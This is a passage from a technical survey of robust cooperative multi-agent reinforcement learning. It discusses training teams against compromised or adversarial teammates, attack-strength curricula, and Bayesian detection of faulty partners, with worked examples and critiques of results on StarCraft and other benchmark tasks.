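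A changing number of protagonists is awkward for QMIX, whose mixing network takes a fixed number of inputs. RADAR instead adds up the protagonists' separate values, as VDN does, and does the same for the antagonists. With $\mathcal D_{pro}$ for the current protagonists and $G$ for their discounted reward, the protagonists' values learn to satisfy

$$\sum_{i \in \mathcal D_{pro}} Q^i(\tau^i, a^i) = \mathbb E\left[\frac{|\mathcal D_{pro}|}{n}\, G\right] .$$

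Each protagonist's share is then $G/n$ on average, however many protagonists there are. Lee and colleagues avoid the problem because an attacked agent stays in the team. Its network still chooses an intended action and supplies a value to the mixing network.

As written, RADAR's procedure never trains the team without an antagonist. It rounds the number of antagonists up, so any ratio above zero produces at least one, and a ratio above $(n-1)/n$ leaves no protagonists. A team of four would have one, two, three or four antagonists equally often.

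Phan and colleagues ran RADAR on the factory and on a predator-prey game, with 20 training runs per method. In the factory, they also tried fixed ratios of antagonists. With four agents, training with no antagonists was better on average than making half the agents antagonists, but with 16 agents, using half was clearly better. RADAR's variable ratio came first or second in every factory test and needed no tuning.

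They then replaced part of each team with agents from separate training runs, some cooperative and some antagonistic, and recorded the lowest score in any test. RADAR had the highest minimum score on three of the four tasks, and ordinary methods were competitive on the fourth, a chase with four predators. With unfamiliar but cooperative partners, RADAR did slightly worse than ordinary methods on three tasks and best in the 16-agent factory. Phan and colleagues attribute the small loss to the extra burden of training with antagonists. If the program rounds as the paper describes, a lack of practice with an intact team may also contribute. The test antagonists came from fixed-ratio versions of RADAR, which probably favours RADAR, and none had trained against the finished teams.

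Opponents that keep learning can make the task impossible. A version of RADAR with a single protagonist improved fastest at first, then declined as the antagonists learned to stall it. In the four-agent factory, an antagonist can block the only entrance, so no policy can get the others through. *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* (2025) describes this as a general problem in cooperative games, where adversarial training rewards agents for self-sabotage and learning stops. Its method requires every agent's policy to be a best response to some possible partner. Blocking the entrance fails this condition because the team would do better if the agent moved, whatever the others were doing. The restriction lets agents keep learning, but it also excludes the behaviour of a hijacked agent, which may block the entrance on purpose.

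### Random groups without an attacker

Random division can help even when nothing goes wrong. Iqbal, Schroeder de Witt and colleagues (2020) observe in *Randomized Entity-wise Factorization for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* that an agent can often ignore much of what it sees. A footballer who has broken through the defence has only the goalkeeper to beat, whether the match is five-a-side or eleven-a-side. Their method, REFIL, teaches agents to recognise such situations by splitting all the units in a game, enemies included, into two random groups.

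The split affects only how the program learns from a game. For each agent, REFIL computes one value from the units in the agent's own group and another from the units outside it. A mixing network combines these $2n$ values into a second estimate of the team value. The training loss is

$$L = (1-\lambda)\, L_{QMIX} + \lambda\, L_{split} ,$$

where $L_{split}$ is the error of the second estimate. The agents play with everything they can normally observe, both in training and afterwards.

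REFIL draws a probability $p$ uniformly between 0 and 1, then puts each unit in the first group with probability $p$. This makes every group size equally likely, as in Lee and colleagues' rule but with no upper limit on the size. Small groups are therefore more common than if a fair coin decided each unit's group. With 16 units, a given pair forms a group of its own in about 1 in 1,000 games, compared with about 1 in 33,000 with a fair coin.

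Iqbal and colleagues tested whether random splits help in a game where the relevant groups are known. Eight agents on a ring of six cells belong to two groups, and each agent has to gather in one cell with the rest of its group. Splitting the agents by their true groups did not significantly improve results over the same network without splits. Random splits did better, and random splits within the true groups did best. Iqbal and colleagues suggest that small random groups let agents reuse experience. Two members of a group may stand in adjacent cells in many different games, and an agent that has learned from the pair alone can recognise the situation in all of them.

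REFIL also beat every method it was compared with on StarCraft maps where team size varied from three to eight units. But agents trained only on random splits ($\lambda = 1$) learned nothing significant, probably because they still had to act on full observations, which this training never used.

These results support random grouping as a way to learn which teammates matter at a given moment, but they do not show that it protects a team from a failing partner. Every agent in REFIL's training games behaves normally, so a marine may learn to ignore a distant teammate without learning what to do when a nearby one stops shooting.

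### Failures that random groups miss

With eight agents, random draws cover the possible groups well. Lee and colleagues train for 10 million steps, which is 200,000 games if a game lasts 50 steps, so each group of four comes up about 570 times. With 100 agents and the same $K = 4$, a given pair would form the first group about eight times, and a given group of four would have only a 1% chance of appearing. Agents can apply what they learn from one group to similar ones, but this works better for interchangeable marines than for specialists. On MMM, the medivac and both marauders form the first group only once in 600 episodes.

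The rarity of each group also weakens the incentive to prepare for it. Training maximises the average over all groups, and on 8m each group of four accounts for one episode in 350. A change in tactics that turned certain defeat into certain victory for one such group would still reduce the average win rate if it lowered the win rate across all other episodes by more than 0.29 percentage points.

A designer could search for the most damaging groups instead of relying on random selection to produce them. *Vulnerable Agent Identification in Large-Scale Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) treats this search as an NP-hard problem, one that no known method solves quickly in every large case. Its method finds harmful groups with a greedy algorithm and reinforcement learning, and also learns to predict how vulnerable each agent is. A training program could use such predictions to select dangerous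 groups more often. Phan and colleagues likewise proposed adaptive sampling as a next step for both ARTS and RADAR.

Lee and colleagues' groups also stay the same for a whole episode, so agents may learn to rely on failures persisting. Suppose that in the ten-round game, partner 2 instead fails in odd rounds and partner 3 in even ones. An agent that switches partners after each failure and otherwise stays earns 0 if it starts with partner 2 and 1 if it starts with partner 3, compared with 6 for working alone.

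The Wolfpack attack also switches victims during a game. In Lee and colleagues' tests on six maps, IBAL teams won an average of 86% of their games under Wolfpack, compared with 40% for ordinary QMIX and 92% for WALL, which had trained against that attack. Training with fixed groups therefore gave considerable protection against changing ones. WALL's lead was largest on 3m, at 13 percentage points, and on MMM, at 11. The change of victims may explain only part of the gap, because Wolfpack also chooses harmful actions by a different rule.

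Two groups cannot represent every loss of contact either. Members of the same group still see each other, so the team never practises with every agent cut off from the others. More groups would cover this case. Iqbal and colleagues note that REFIL could use any number without extra computation, but warn that agents might then learn to attend to too few of the units around them.

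## Controlling and raising the strength of attacks

Random groups determine which agents fail in training, but the designer must also decide how often and how badly they fail. If attacks are too weak, the team can ignore them and learns nothing from them. Suppose one tactic works only if a partner does its part for five steps in a row, while a safer tactic works 80% of the time whatever the partner does. If an attacker overrides the partner with probability $p$ at each step, the first tactic works with probability $(1-p)^5$, which is 95% at $p = 0.01$ and stays above 80% until $p$ reaches about 0.044. Below that level, the team does best by relying on its partner and has no reason to learn the safer tactic.

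Attacks that are strong from the start can leave the team with no successes to learn from. Suppose an untrained team wins one game in 100 by luck when nobody attacks it, and one in 10,000 under constant attack. In 1,000 games, it would win about ten times without attacks, but would have only about a 10% chance of winning even once with them. StarCraft's reward reduces this problem because a team earns points for damage even in battles it loses.

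The usual remedy is a curriculum, which starts with easy attacks and makes them harder as the learner improves. Researchers tried this on image classifiers and single robots before applying it to cooperative teams.

### Lessons for image classifiers

*Curriculum Adversarial Training* (Cai, Du and colleagues, 2018) trained classifiers to withstand small changes to an image's pixels. The attack takes $k$ gradient steps, each $1/k$ of the permitted change. With one step it is the fast gradient sign method, and with more steps it finds more harmful changes. An earlier method used a strong seven-step attack from the beginning of training on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs. When Cai and colleagues repeated it, the model overfitted to the attack: accuracy on attacked test images peaked at about 45% and then fell, while accuracy on attacked training images kept rising.

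Cai and colleagues began training without attacks. After each pass through the training data, the program measured the share of held-out images that the model classified correctly under every attack up to the current strength, $k$. When that share had not improved for ten passes, the program restored the best version of the model and raised $k$ by one.

The curriculum did not work by itself. The table gives the percentage of test images that the larger of two networks classified correctly under every attack in the test. SVHN is a set of photographed house numbers.

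| Training | CIFAR-10 | SVHN |
|---|---|---|
| Strong attack from the start | 46.2 | 40.4 |
| Curriculum alone | 41.4 | 0.01 |
| Curriculum and mixing | 1.2 | 0.25 |
| Mixing and quantization, no curriculum | 35.3 | 41.9 |
| Curriculum and quantization | 61.3 | 67.8 |
| All three | 69.3 | 74.6 |

One cause was forgetting of earlier attacks. On SVHN, a model's accuracy against the six-step attack was almost perfect after lesson seven but fell below 10% during lesson nine. Mixing prevents this by putting equal numbers of images attacked at each earlier strength into every batch. Models trained this way defended well against the strengths covered in training, but stronger attacks still defeated them.

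Quantization, which rounds each pixel to one of 16 brightness levels, helped with the stronger attacks. On CIFAR-10 the attacker may change a pixel by at most 8/255, so after rounding it can usually move the pixel by only one level, and a careful attack often produces the same image as a crude one. Cai and colleagues acknowledge that others had easily broken quantization when it was the only defence. StarCraft teams have no obvious equivalent of this step. The finding about forgetting applies more widely, since a team that moves on to severe attacks may also lose its ability to handle mild ones.

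### Better aim or more force

*Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning via Bounded Rationality Curricula* (Reddi, Tölle and colleagues, 2023) strengthens attacks on single robots by improving the adversary's choices rather than making its pushes harder. Its method, QARL, builds on RARL, in which an adversary pushes a simulated robot as it learns. As in Zhou and colleagues' SDor, the QARL adversary picks each push with probability proportional to $\exp(-Q/\alpha)$. Here $Q$ is the robot's expected return after the push, and the temperature $\alpha$ controls how often the adversary makes poor choices.

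The table applies this to the earlier marine example, where the team value is 16 for shooting, 10 for retreating and 6 for stopping.

| Temperature $\alpha$ | Stop | Retreat | Shoot | Average team value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 35% | 34% | 32% | 10.5 |
| 4 | 69% | 25% | 6% | 7.6 |
| 1 | 98% | 2% | under 0.1% | 6.1 |

At a high temperature the attacker acts almost at random, and at a low one it nearly always picks the worst action.

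QARL draws $\alpha$ from a probability distribution $p$ and moves that distribution towards a target close to zero. At each update it solves

$$\min_{p}\; D_{KL}(p \,\|\, p_{target}) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb E_{\alpha \sim p}[J(\alpha)] \ge \xi, \qquad D_{KL}(p \,\|\, p_{old}) \le \epsilon .$$

The first constraint keeps the robot's average return $J$ above a floor $\xi$. For a hopping robot, Reddi and colleagues set the floor at 5 and regard a policy with a lower return as a catastrophic failure. If the return drops below the floor, the program holds the temperature or raises it again, which can make the attack easier to withstand. The second constraint uses $\epsilon$ to limit each change in temperature. When $\epsilon$ was too small, the adversary was still making poor choices at the end of training. When it was too large, the adversary changed faster than the robot could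 adapt, and the curriculum stalled.

Reddi and colleagues also applied the same automatic rule to the adversary's maximum force. They compared both versions with a 2022 method by Sheng and colleagues, which raises the force on a fixed schedule, and with RARL at full force throughout. The table gives average changes over 15 control problems, relative to training without an adversary. "Performance" is the return against a new adversary trained against the finished robot, although the paper's discussion also calls it nominal. "Robustness" is the return without an adversary when properties such as mass and friction change.

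| Training | Performance | Robustness |
|---|---|---|
| RARL, full force throughout | −5.7% | +10.1% |
| RARL with noisy updates | −16.6% | +20.0% |
| Force raised on a timetable | −18.0% | +11.7% |
| Force raised automatically | −14.7% | −3.3% |
| QARL | +4.2% | +48.7% |

Raising the force automatically did worse on both measures than using full force from the start, possibly because an adversary with good aim but little force lets the robot practice correcting only small pushes. A random adversary with full force exposes the robot to large pushes early, though they seldom come at the worst moment. The force curriculum did better in a maze where wind blew a four-legged robot sideways. QARL's robot learned to anchor one leg and withstood wind four times as strong as in training. The force curriculum was the only other method that sometimes succeeded in such wind.

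### Several kinds of uncertainty at once

A team in the real world may face wrong observations, failed actions and unexpected rewards at the same time. *Robustness to Multi-Modal Environment Uncertainty in MARL using Curriculum Learning*, a 2023 workshop paper, studied this combination because earlier multi-agent work had usually varied only one at a time. It proposed a general curriculum-based training method and reported state-of-the-art robustness in both cooperative and competitive tasks.

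A curriculum is harder to design when it covers several kinds of uncertainty. With three kinds and ten levels of each, there are 1,000 combinations. A curriculum that raises one kind of uncertainty by one level at a time passes through only 28 of them from the easiest to the hardest. The team may never practise with a combination such as severe sensor noise and reliable actions, so the order in which the levels are raised affects what it learns.

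### Fifteen increases on 8m

Lee and colleagues raise the probability that the attacker overrides the first group's actions. Their other attack, which hides the two groups from each other, has no such schedule. With $K$ for the largest permitted group, the program draws the override probability from a range and raises the top of that range when the team is doing well:

$$P_{act} \sim \text{Unif}\Big(\tfrac1K,\; P_{max}\Big), \qquad P_{max} \leftarrow \begin{cases} \min(1,\; 1.1\,P_{max}) & \text{if average success is at least } 80\% \\ P_{max} & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

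Lee and colleagues do not state the starting value of $P_{max}$. If it starts at the minimum, which is 1/4 on 8m, where $K = 4$, it needs 15 increases to reach 1, because $1.1^{14}$ is 3.80 and $1.1^{15}$ is 4.18. The last column of the table averages over all group sizes, including zero.

| Increases | $P_{max}$ | Average override probability | Attacked marines per step, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
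| 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 5 | 0.40 | 0.33 | 0.65 |
| 10 | 0.65 | 0.45 | 0.9 |
| 15 | 1 | 0.625 | 1.25 |

The program keeps drawing low probabilities after the maximum has risen, so the team continues to practise against mild attacks. This serves the same purpose as mixing did for the image classifiers.

The rule does not limit how fast the maximum rises. The pseudocode updates the probability in every training iteration, so a team that stayed above 80% could go through all 15 increases in 15 iterations. The teams also start out competent, because Lee and colleagues begin with a QMIX team already trained for a million steps. In practice, the pace of the schedule depends on how the program averages success, which the paper does not specify.

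The average can also hide failure against the hardest attacks. On 8m, groups of four appear in only a fifth of episodes, so a team that lost all of those games and won all the others would have a success rate of exactly 80% in training. If the program averages over training games, it would keep raising the maximum even though the team had not learned to handle groups of four.

Teams can reach a threshold of 80% on easy maps but may never reach it on other tasks. In Level-Based Foraging with five agents, the fully trained team succeeded 83% of the time without an attack and 70% under the interaction-breaking attack. If the same threshold applies there, the maximum probably rose little, if at all. For tasks without a success rate, Lee and colleagues use the average return, which requires a new threshold for each task.

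With $K = 1$, the minimum is already 1, so the attack strength cannot increase. Lee and colleagues use this setting on 3m, on 2s3z, on the map with three stalkers against three zealots, and on all three SMACv2 maps. The attacked agent then loses all its actions from the first training game. The half of the episodes without an attack and the million steps of earlier training seem to give the team enough success to learn from. On 2s3z, the team trained this way won 78.7% of its games under the interaction-breaking attack, compared with 3.1% for ordinary QMIX, so a gradual increase is not always necessary.

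### How much the schedule contributes

Lee and colleagues tested the schedule on 8m by fixing the override probability at 1/4 and disabling one marine in the test. The team did better than one trained with ordinary QMIX but worse than one trained with the schedule. The gradual increase may not have caused the difference, because the fixed version also attacked less. Its average probability was 0.25 throughout, whereas the average under the full schedule can rise to 0.625. A comparison that drew probabilities between 1/4 and 1 from the first game onward would separate the two explanations, but the paper does not include one.

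A second test varied the minimum probability on 2s3z and 8m, again with one unit disabled. With a very low minimum, the attacker rarely struck and robustness improved more slowly, while a very high minimum led to attacks that disrupted learning. On average, $1/K$ worked best. That is the highest probability possible on 2s3z, so the harm from an excessive minimum must have occurred on 8m.

The tests under the interaction-breaking attack also fix the override probability at $1/K$. The trained team's 88.4% win rate on 8m was therefore measured at the lowest override probability it met in training, and does not show how the team would do against an attacker that overrides a whole group in every step.

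Lee and colleagues' schedule changes how often the attacker acts but not how it chooses its actions, which makes it closer to Reddi and colleagues' force curriculum than to QARL. No experiment has tested whether a StarCraft team would learn more from an attacker that acts often but chooses its actions badly at first.

### A switcher that pays for each failure

A designer can also leave the attack's timing to a learned attacker and charge it for every attack. Mguni and colleagues do this in MARTA, where a switcher picks which agent fails and when, and a separate adversary controls the failing agent. With $g_t = 0$ for no failure and $g_t = i$ for a failure of agent $i$, the switcher maximises

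$$v_S = -\,\mathbb E\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t \big(r_t + c\,\mathbb 1(g_t \ne 0)\big)\Big],$$

while the team maximises the usual sum of rewards $r_t$. The switcher gains when the team loses reward, but pays a cost $c$ for each step in which an agent fails.

The switcher attacks only when the expected damage exceeds the cost $c$. In the marine example, forcing the marine to stop instead of shooting lowers the team value by 10. At $c = 8$ the switcher would attack then, but not when a failure would lower it by only 3. As $c$ approaches zero, the switcher can gain from attacking in almost every state, which Mguni and colleagues expect to make the team overcautious. In Traffic Junction, a grid where cars must cross intersections without colliding, the switcher caused fewer failures as the cost rose, and concentrated them at the intersections and at the points where cars enter and leave.

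When a suitable cost isn't obvious, the designer can instead give the switcher a budget of at most $n$ failures. The switcher tracks how many remain, much as the attackers in Yuan and colleagues' work do with their budget $K$. A budget is easier to interpret than a cost because it is a number of failures and does not depend on the scale of the reward.

### Who moves first

Mguni and colleagues' Theorem 3.1 states that the game between the switcher and the team has a single value, whichever side commits to its policy first. The proof uses a version of the Bellman equation. With $Q$ for the reward in one step plus the discounted value of what follows, the value of a state is

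$$v(s) = \min\Big\{\, c + \min_{i,\,a^i}\; \max_{\boldsymbol a^{-i}} Q(s, a^i, \boldsymbol a^{-i}),\;\; \max_{\boldsymbol a} Q(s, \boldsymbol a) \Big\},$$

where $\boldsymbol a^{-i}$ are the actions of everyone except agent $i$. The inner minimum and maximum fix an order of moves: the switcher picks the failing agent and its action, and the other agents then choose their responses. In training, the other agents choose without knowing who will fail or how.

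The matching game pays 8 for two Bs, 2 for two As and 1 for a mismatch. Suppose agent 1 fails and plays A. Under the equation, agent 2 can respond with A in the same step and get 2. In actual play, agent 2 has already chosen B and gets 1. Even if agent 2 knew that agent 1 was about to fail, but not how, it could guarantee an average of only 1.875, by choosing A with probability 7/8.

The proof shows that the equation has only one solution. One of its three cases is false as written, but the other two are enough for the argument. Uniqueness does not show that the order of moves is irrelevant, because a different order would give a different equation, also with one solution. As the example of the two defenders showed, swapping the minimum and maximum can change the result. The equation also adds $c$ to the amount that the team maximises, as if the team received the switcher's cost, but in training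 the team receives only the ordinary reward.

The order of moves would matter less if failures lasted long enough for partners to notice and respond. But in Mguni and colleagues' settings, each failure has a probability between 0.5 and 0.95 of ending at each step, so it lasts at most two steps on average. The switcher can start another failure immediately, but it incurs another penalty.

### Results with MARTA

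Mguni and colleagues added MARTA to QMIX and VDN on six tasks. The table gives average returns when agents fail at random times during testing, with standard deviations over three training runs. In SimpleTag, several pursuers try to catch one evader. Failure settings differ between the QMIX and VDN tests, so only neighbouring columns are comparable.

| Task | QMIX | QMIX with MARTA | VDN | VDN with MARTA |
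|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic Junction | −54.2 ± 1.1 | −48.2 ± 4.7 | −40.1 ± 2.2 | −24.9 ± 0.8 |
| Level-Based Foraging | 0.65 ± 0.28 | 0.94 ± 0.04 | 0.94 ± 0.00 | 0.97 ± 0.02 |
| SimpleTag | 395 ± 15 | 480 ± 26 | 347 ± 19 | 420 ± 6 |
| 3m | 1.14 ± 0.53 | 2.45 ± 0.46 | 2.57 ± 3.14 | 5.57 ± 1.74 |
| 8m | 4.18 ± 0.36 | 4.57 ± 0.45 | 5.08 ± 0.38 | 5.58 ± 0.54 |
| 2s3z | 4.87 ± 0.03 | 6.08 ± 0.64 | 6.05 ± 0.35 | 7.31 ± 0.57 |

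MARTA raised the average return in all twelve comparisons. The largest gain, 116.7% for VDN on 3m, is among the least certain, because without MARTA the standard deviation of the return is larger than its average. The gains on 8m are about as large as the spread between runs. The StarCraft returns are also low. In Lin and colleagues' experiment, a team that won nearly every game scored 20, so if the scale is the same, teams trained with MARTA probably still lost most of their games.

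In the chase, a team trained with MARTA's learned switcher did much better than one whose partners failed at random moments, which is the most useful comparison for judging the switcher. MARTA also beat M3DDPG there when both built on MADDPG. In Traffic Junction, ordinary QMIX got worse as failures became more frequent in testing, while the team trained with MARTA did not. However, training with MARTA was slower at first, and the QMIX version's return, averaged over all of training, was 42% worse than ordinary QMIX's.

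Mguni and colleagues did not compare MARTA with ROMANCE, WALL or IBAL, arguing that most other robust methods assume different threats. It is therefore unclear whether a learned switcher trains better teams than a simple schedule.

### What the designer has to know

Each method replaces the choice of a fixed attack strength with other choices.

| Method | What the designer sets | When attacks get harder | Can they ease? |
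|---|---|---|---|
| Cai and colleagues | A ranked series of attacks and the strongest one | Accuracy has stopped improving | No |
| QARL | The lowest acceptable return and the largest change per update | Return stays above the floor | Yes |
| Lee and colleagues | Group size, success threshold and growth rate | Average success reaches 80% | No |
| MARTA | A cost or a budget | A failure would do more damage than it costs | Yes |

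Cai and colleagues wait until the learner stops improving before they strengthen the attack, so they don't need to estimate how good it can become. Lee and colleagues' threshold requires such an estimate, because the attack never grows if the learner can't reach 80%. QARL's floor is easier to choose, since a designer usually knows what a useless policy looks like before knowing what a good one can achieve.

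MARTA's cost has to match the scale of the reward. If every reward is multiplied by ten, the same cost is only a tenth of the deterrent. The cost also affects when the switcher stops causing a failure. If the team learns to limit the damage from a failure to 7 points and the cost is 8, the switcher no longer gains by causing it. The team then stops practising the response and may forget it, until failures become damaging enough for the switcher to resume. Choosing the cost therefore also means choosing how much damage from each failure to leave uncorrected. Lee and colleagues' schedule works in the opposite direction, adding attacks as the team gets better at withstanding them.

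## Policies that infer which partner is compromised

An agent that works out during play whether its partner is compromised can respond differently in each case. The joint-or-solo game shows how much that can be worth. Suppose again that an attacker overrides the partner with probability $p$, which is equally likely to be 0 or 0.7. The best fixed choice is joint, which averages 0.65. An agent that knows $p$ plays joint when it is 0 and solo when it is 0.7, so it averages

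$$\tfrac12 (1 + 0.6) = 0.8 .$$

An agent that starts without knowing $p$ can still get most of this benefit if $p$ stays the same for ten rounds. As in the earlier ten-round game, it plays joint until the first failure and solo from then on. With a healthy partner it collects 10. With a compromised one it plays joint for about 1.43 rounds on average, earning 0.3 less per round than it would solo, so it collects about 5.57. The average of the two cases is 7.79, or 0.78 per round.

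The agent's belief about its partner follows Bayes' rule. With $\theta$ for the partner's condition and $x_t$ for what the agent sees in round $t$,

$$b_{t+1}(\theta) \propto b_t(\theta)\, P(x_t \mid \theta) .$$

One successful joint round lowers the probability that the partner is compromised from 50% to 23%, and a second lowers it to 8%. A failure raises it to 100%, because a healthy partner never fails in this game. If healthy partners failed in 5% of rounds, a failure in the first round would raise it to 93%.

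### Scoring a partner's actions

Most tasks give no such clear sign of failure, so an agent has to judge its partner's actions. In *Decentralized Anomaly Detection in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Kazari, Shereen and Dán (2023) train a recurrent network on games without attacks to predict a partner's next action from the observer's own history. The observer scores each action by the logarithm of the ratio between its predicted probability and that of the most likely action. If the network predicts an 80% chance of shooting and a 4% chance of stopping, shooting scores 0 and stopping scores −3. The observer raises an alarm when the average score falls below a threshold.

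On MMM, where a battle can last 150 steps, this detector took fewer than ten steps on average to catch an attacker that minimises the team's reward, with almost no false alarms. When the attack began at a random moment in the first half of the battle, detection took up to about 20 steps. Good behaviour before an attack raises the average and can delay an alarm. Suppose normal actions average −0.2, attacked ones −3, and the threshold is −1. After 40 normal steps, an average over the whole game needs 17 attacked steps to cross the threshold, while an average over the last ten steps needs only three. But short averages are noisy, so they require a lower threshold to avoid false alarms, and Kazari and colleagues found that very short windows made detection slower overall.

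Kazari, Shereen and Dán (2025), in *Distributed Detection of Adversarial Attacks in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, deal with unknown starting times by keeping a running total of suspicion, a method called CUSUM. For unusually low scores, the total is

$$c_t = \max\Big(0,\; c_{t-1} + \frac{m - z_t}{\sigma} - w\Big) ,$$

where $z_t$ is the latest score, $m$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of normal scores, and $w$ is an allowance for ordinary variation. The total can't fall below zero, so a partner can't build up credit by behaving well.

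Attackers that do a lot of damage usually behave in noticeably abnormal ways. In four tasks with continuous actions, the 2025 detector almost perfectly separated games with a reward-minimising attacker from normal ones. Its AUC, the chance that it ranks an attacked game as more suspicious than a normal one, was at least 0.993. Kazari and colleagues conclude that only attacks with very limited impact can stay partly hidden, but their own results for the World Comm task contradict this. An agent acting at random lowered the team's reward from 37.6 to 30.4, about two thirds of the damage done by the strongest attacker, yet the AUC was only 0.677. The 2023 work has a clearer counterexample in Level-Based Foraging, where one attacker did as much damage as the reward-minimising one, but the detector caught it only about 20% of the time.

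### A partner that waits

A saboteur can also hide by helping at first. This does not help the saboteur in the ten-round game, because each round of help gives the team 1 instead of the 0.6 it would get from solo. It does help if the last round counts ten times as much, so that joint yields 10 and solo 6. If the saboteur fails in the first round, the agent switches to solo and collects 10.8 in total. If the saboteur helps for nine rounds and fails in the tenth, the agent collects only 9.

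After nine rounds of help, an agent that considers only $p = 0$ and $p = 0.7$ puts the chance of a compromised partner at about one in 50,000. Adding the patient saboteur as a possibility does not solve the problem, because a patient saboteur and a healthy partner are equally likely to help for nine rounds. If the agent considers only those two and starts with a 10% chance of a saboteur, its estimate is still 10% before the last round, so it plays joint. It would play solo only if its starting estimate were above 40%. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) warns that if agents must suspect their teammates of secret malice, they may do best to stop cooperating.

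### Acting on a belief

Detecting a compromised partner does not determine how the team should respond. In *Byzantine Robust Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning as a Bayesian Game*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2023) make each agent's belief about which agents are compromised an input to its policy. In a Byzantine failure, a member may behave in any way, and the others do not know which member it is. Before each episode, every agent is randomly assigned a type $\theta^i$, 0 for cooperative or 1 for adversarial, which stays fixed for the episode. Half the training episodes have no adversary, and the other half have one, equally likely to be any agent.

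With $H$ for the agents' history, $\hat\pi$ for the attacker's policy and $V_\theta$ for the team's value under type $\theta$, the team can pursue either of two objectives:

$$\max_{\boldsymbol\pi}\, \mathbb E_{p(\theta)}\Big[\min_{\hat\pi} V_\theta(s)\Big] \quad \text{(ex ante)}, \qquad \max_{\boldsymbol\pi}\, \mathbb E_{p(\theta \mid H)}\Big[\min_{\hat\pi} V_\theta(s)\Big] \quad \text{(ex interim)} .$$

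The ex ante and ex interim objectives differ in whether agents update their beliefs. An ex ante policy is best given the beliefs held before play, and an ex interim policy is best given the current belief. Under the ex ante formula, an agent weighs the types by their original probabilities even after it has watched a partner misbehave, so in the ten-round game it would keep playing joint after a failure. This is a narrow reading of "ex ante", since a plan made before play can include responses to evidence, such as "joint until the first failure".

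Li, Guo and colleagues prove that, as time goes to infinity, the ex interim policy does at least as well as the ex ante one against the worst-case attacker, whatever the true type. Their proof relies on the belief about the type converging to the truth. A saboteur prevents this for as long as it acts like a healthy partner, and a battle may end before the belief has converged.

Agents can't apply Bayes' rule exactly in deployment because they don't know the other agents' policies. EIR-MAPPO (ex interim robust MAPPO) therefore trains a recurrent belief network to estimate the types from each agent's history, with the simulator supplying the true types during training. The team and its attackers learn together, but the attackers update more often so that the team faces nearly the worst attack on its current policy.

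Li, Guo and colleagues tested EIR-MAPPO on a two-agent matrix game, Level-Based Foraging with four agents, and a StarCraft battle of four marines against three. They froze each trained team and trained a new attacker against each member in turn. In all three tasks, EIR-MAPPO came close to the highest reward achievable under attack and did as well as a version that was told each agent's true type. Without an attacker, it performed about as well as MAPPO. Its average reward over a wider range of attacks, including random actions and false observations, was higher than the baselines' by 5.81% in the matrix game, 5.88% in foraging and 25.45% in StarCraft.

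The StarCraft battles show how a mistaken belief about a partner can hurt a team. In one game, the compromised marine advanced, and two half-healthy teammates in an ex ante team retreated as if help were coming. The enemy then killed another teammate that was low on health. In the EIR-MAPPO team, marines low on health retreated while a healthy one moved forward to shield them.

However, the comparison with the ex ante team may overstate the value of beliefs. According to the published settings, both teams used a policy network without memory, and only the beliefs used a recurrent network. The ex ante team therefore could not remember a partner's earlier behaviour, and a recurrent policy without an explicit belief might have reduced the difference between the teams.

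### Grading attackers by severity

EIR-MAPPO trains only against attackers that try to do as much damage as possible. Kazari and Dán argue that this leaves a team unprepared for faults and for attackers with other aims. Their method, BATPAL (Bayesian type-partitioned adversarial learning), covers more types by grading attackers according to the damage they do.

Teammates can't see what an attacker wants, so BATPAL measures its effect on a reference team $\pi_0$, which trains without attacks. Let $V_{max}$ be the reference team's normal value, and $V_{min}$ the lowest value to which an attacker controlling agent $v$ can reduce it. The severity of an attacker $\rho$ is the share of this possible damage that it does:

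$$\eta_\rho = \frac{V_{max} - V(\pi_0, \rho)}{V_{max} - V_{min}} .$$

BATPAL divides the attackers for each victim into $K$ bands by severity, with band $k$ covering severities above $(k-1)/K$ and up to $k/K$. The team trains against the most harmful attacker in each band, and chooses its response based on its belief about which agent is the victim and which band the attacker is in.

In the joint-or-solo game, the reference agent plays joint, which gives a reward of 1 normally and 0 if the attacker always overrides the partner, so an attacker's severity is $p$. The table shows what an agent does against a mild attacker with $p = 0.1$ if it correctly identifies the attacker's band and prepares for the worst attacker in that band.

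| Number of bands $K$ | Band containing $p = 0.1$ | Worst attacker in the band | Agent's choice | Reward at $p = 0.1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 to 1 | $p = 1$ | Solo | 0.6 |
| 2 | 0 to 0.5 | $p = 0.5$ | Solo | 0.6 |
| 4 | 0 to 0.25 | $p = 0.25$ | Joint | 0.9 |

Narrower bands therefore make the agent less cautious with mild attackers, but they also require it to tell more bands apart.

### What the regret bound guarantees

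Regret is the difference between the best value any team could achieve against a given attacker and the value this team achieves. Kazari and Dán prove that if a team trains for the worst attacker in band $k$, its regret against any attacker in that band is at most

$$\frac{k\,(V_{max} - V_{min})}{K} .$$

On 2s3z they use $V_{max} = 15.3$ and $V_{min} = 4$, so with four bands each one covers 2.825 points of damage.

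| Band | Reference team's value under attack | Largest possible regret |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12.475 to 15.3 | 2.825 |
| 2 | 9.65 to 12.475 | 5.65 |
| 3 | 6.825 to 9.65 | 8.475 |
| 4 | 4 to 6.825 | 11.3 |

An attacker that lowers the reference team's value to 11 has a severity of $4.3/11.3 = 0.38$, which puts it in band 2. The reference team gets at least 9.65 against every attacker in band 2, so a team trained for the worst case in that band must guarantee at least as much. No team can get more than $V_{max} = 15.3$ against this attacker, so the trained team's regret is at most $15.3 - 9.65 = 5.65$.

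The same argument shows that the reference team also meets the bound, although it has no defence. Its regret against this attacker is at most $15.3 - 11 = 4.3$. The bound therefore guarantees only that training for a band won't leave a team worse off than the bottom of that band. It also applies to a separate policy for each victim and band, whereas BATPAL trains one policy that must infer both.

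A second result is meant to show that attackers in different bands behave differently. It gives a lower bound on the average KL divergence between their policies, but with four bands, $\gamma = 0.99$ and the 2s3z values, that bound is only about 0.0005, roughly the divergence between a fair coin and one that lands heads 51.6% of the time. This is too small to establish that the bands produce usefully different attackers, so that has to be tested experimentally.

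### One attacker in two environments

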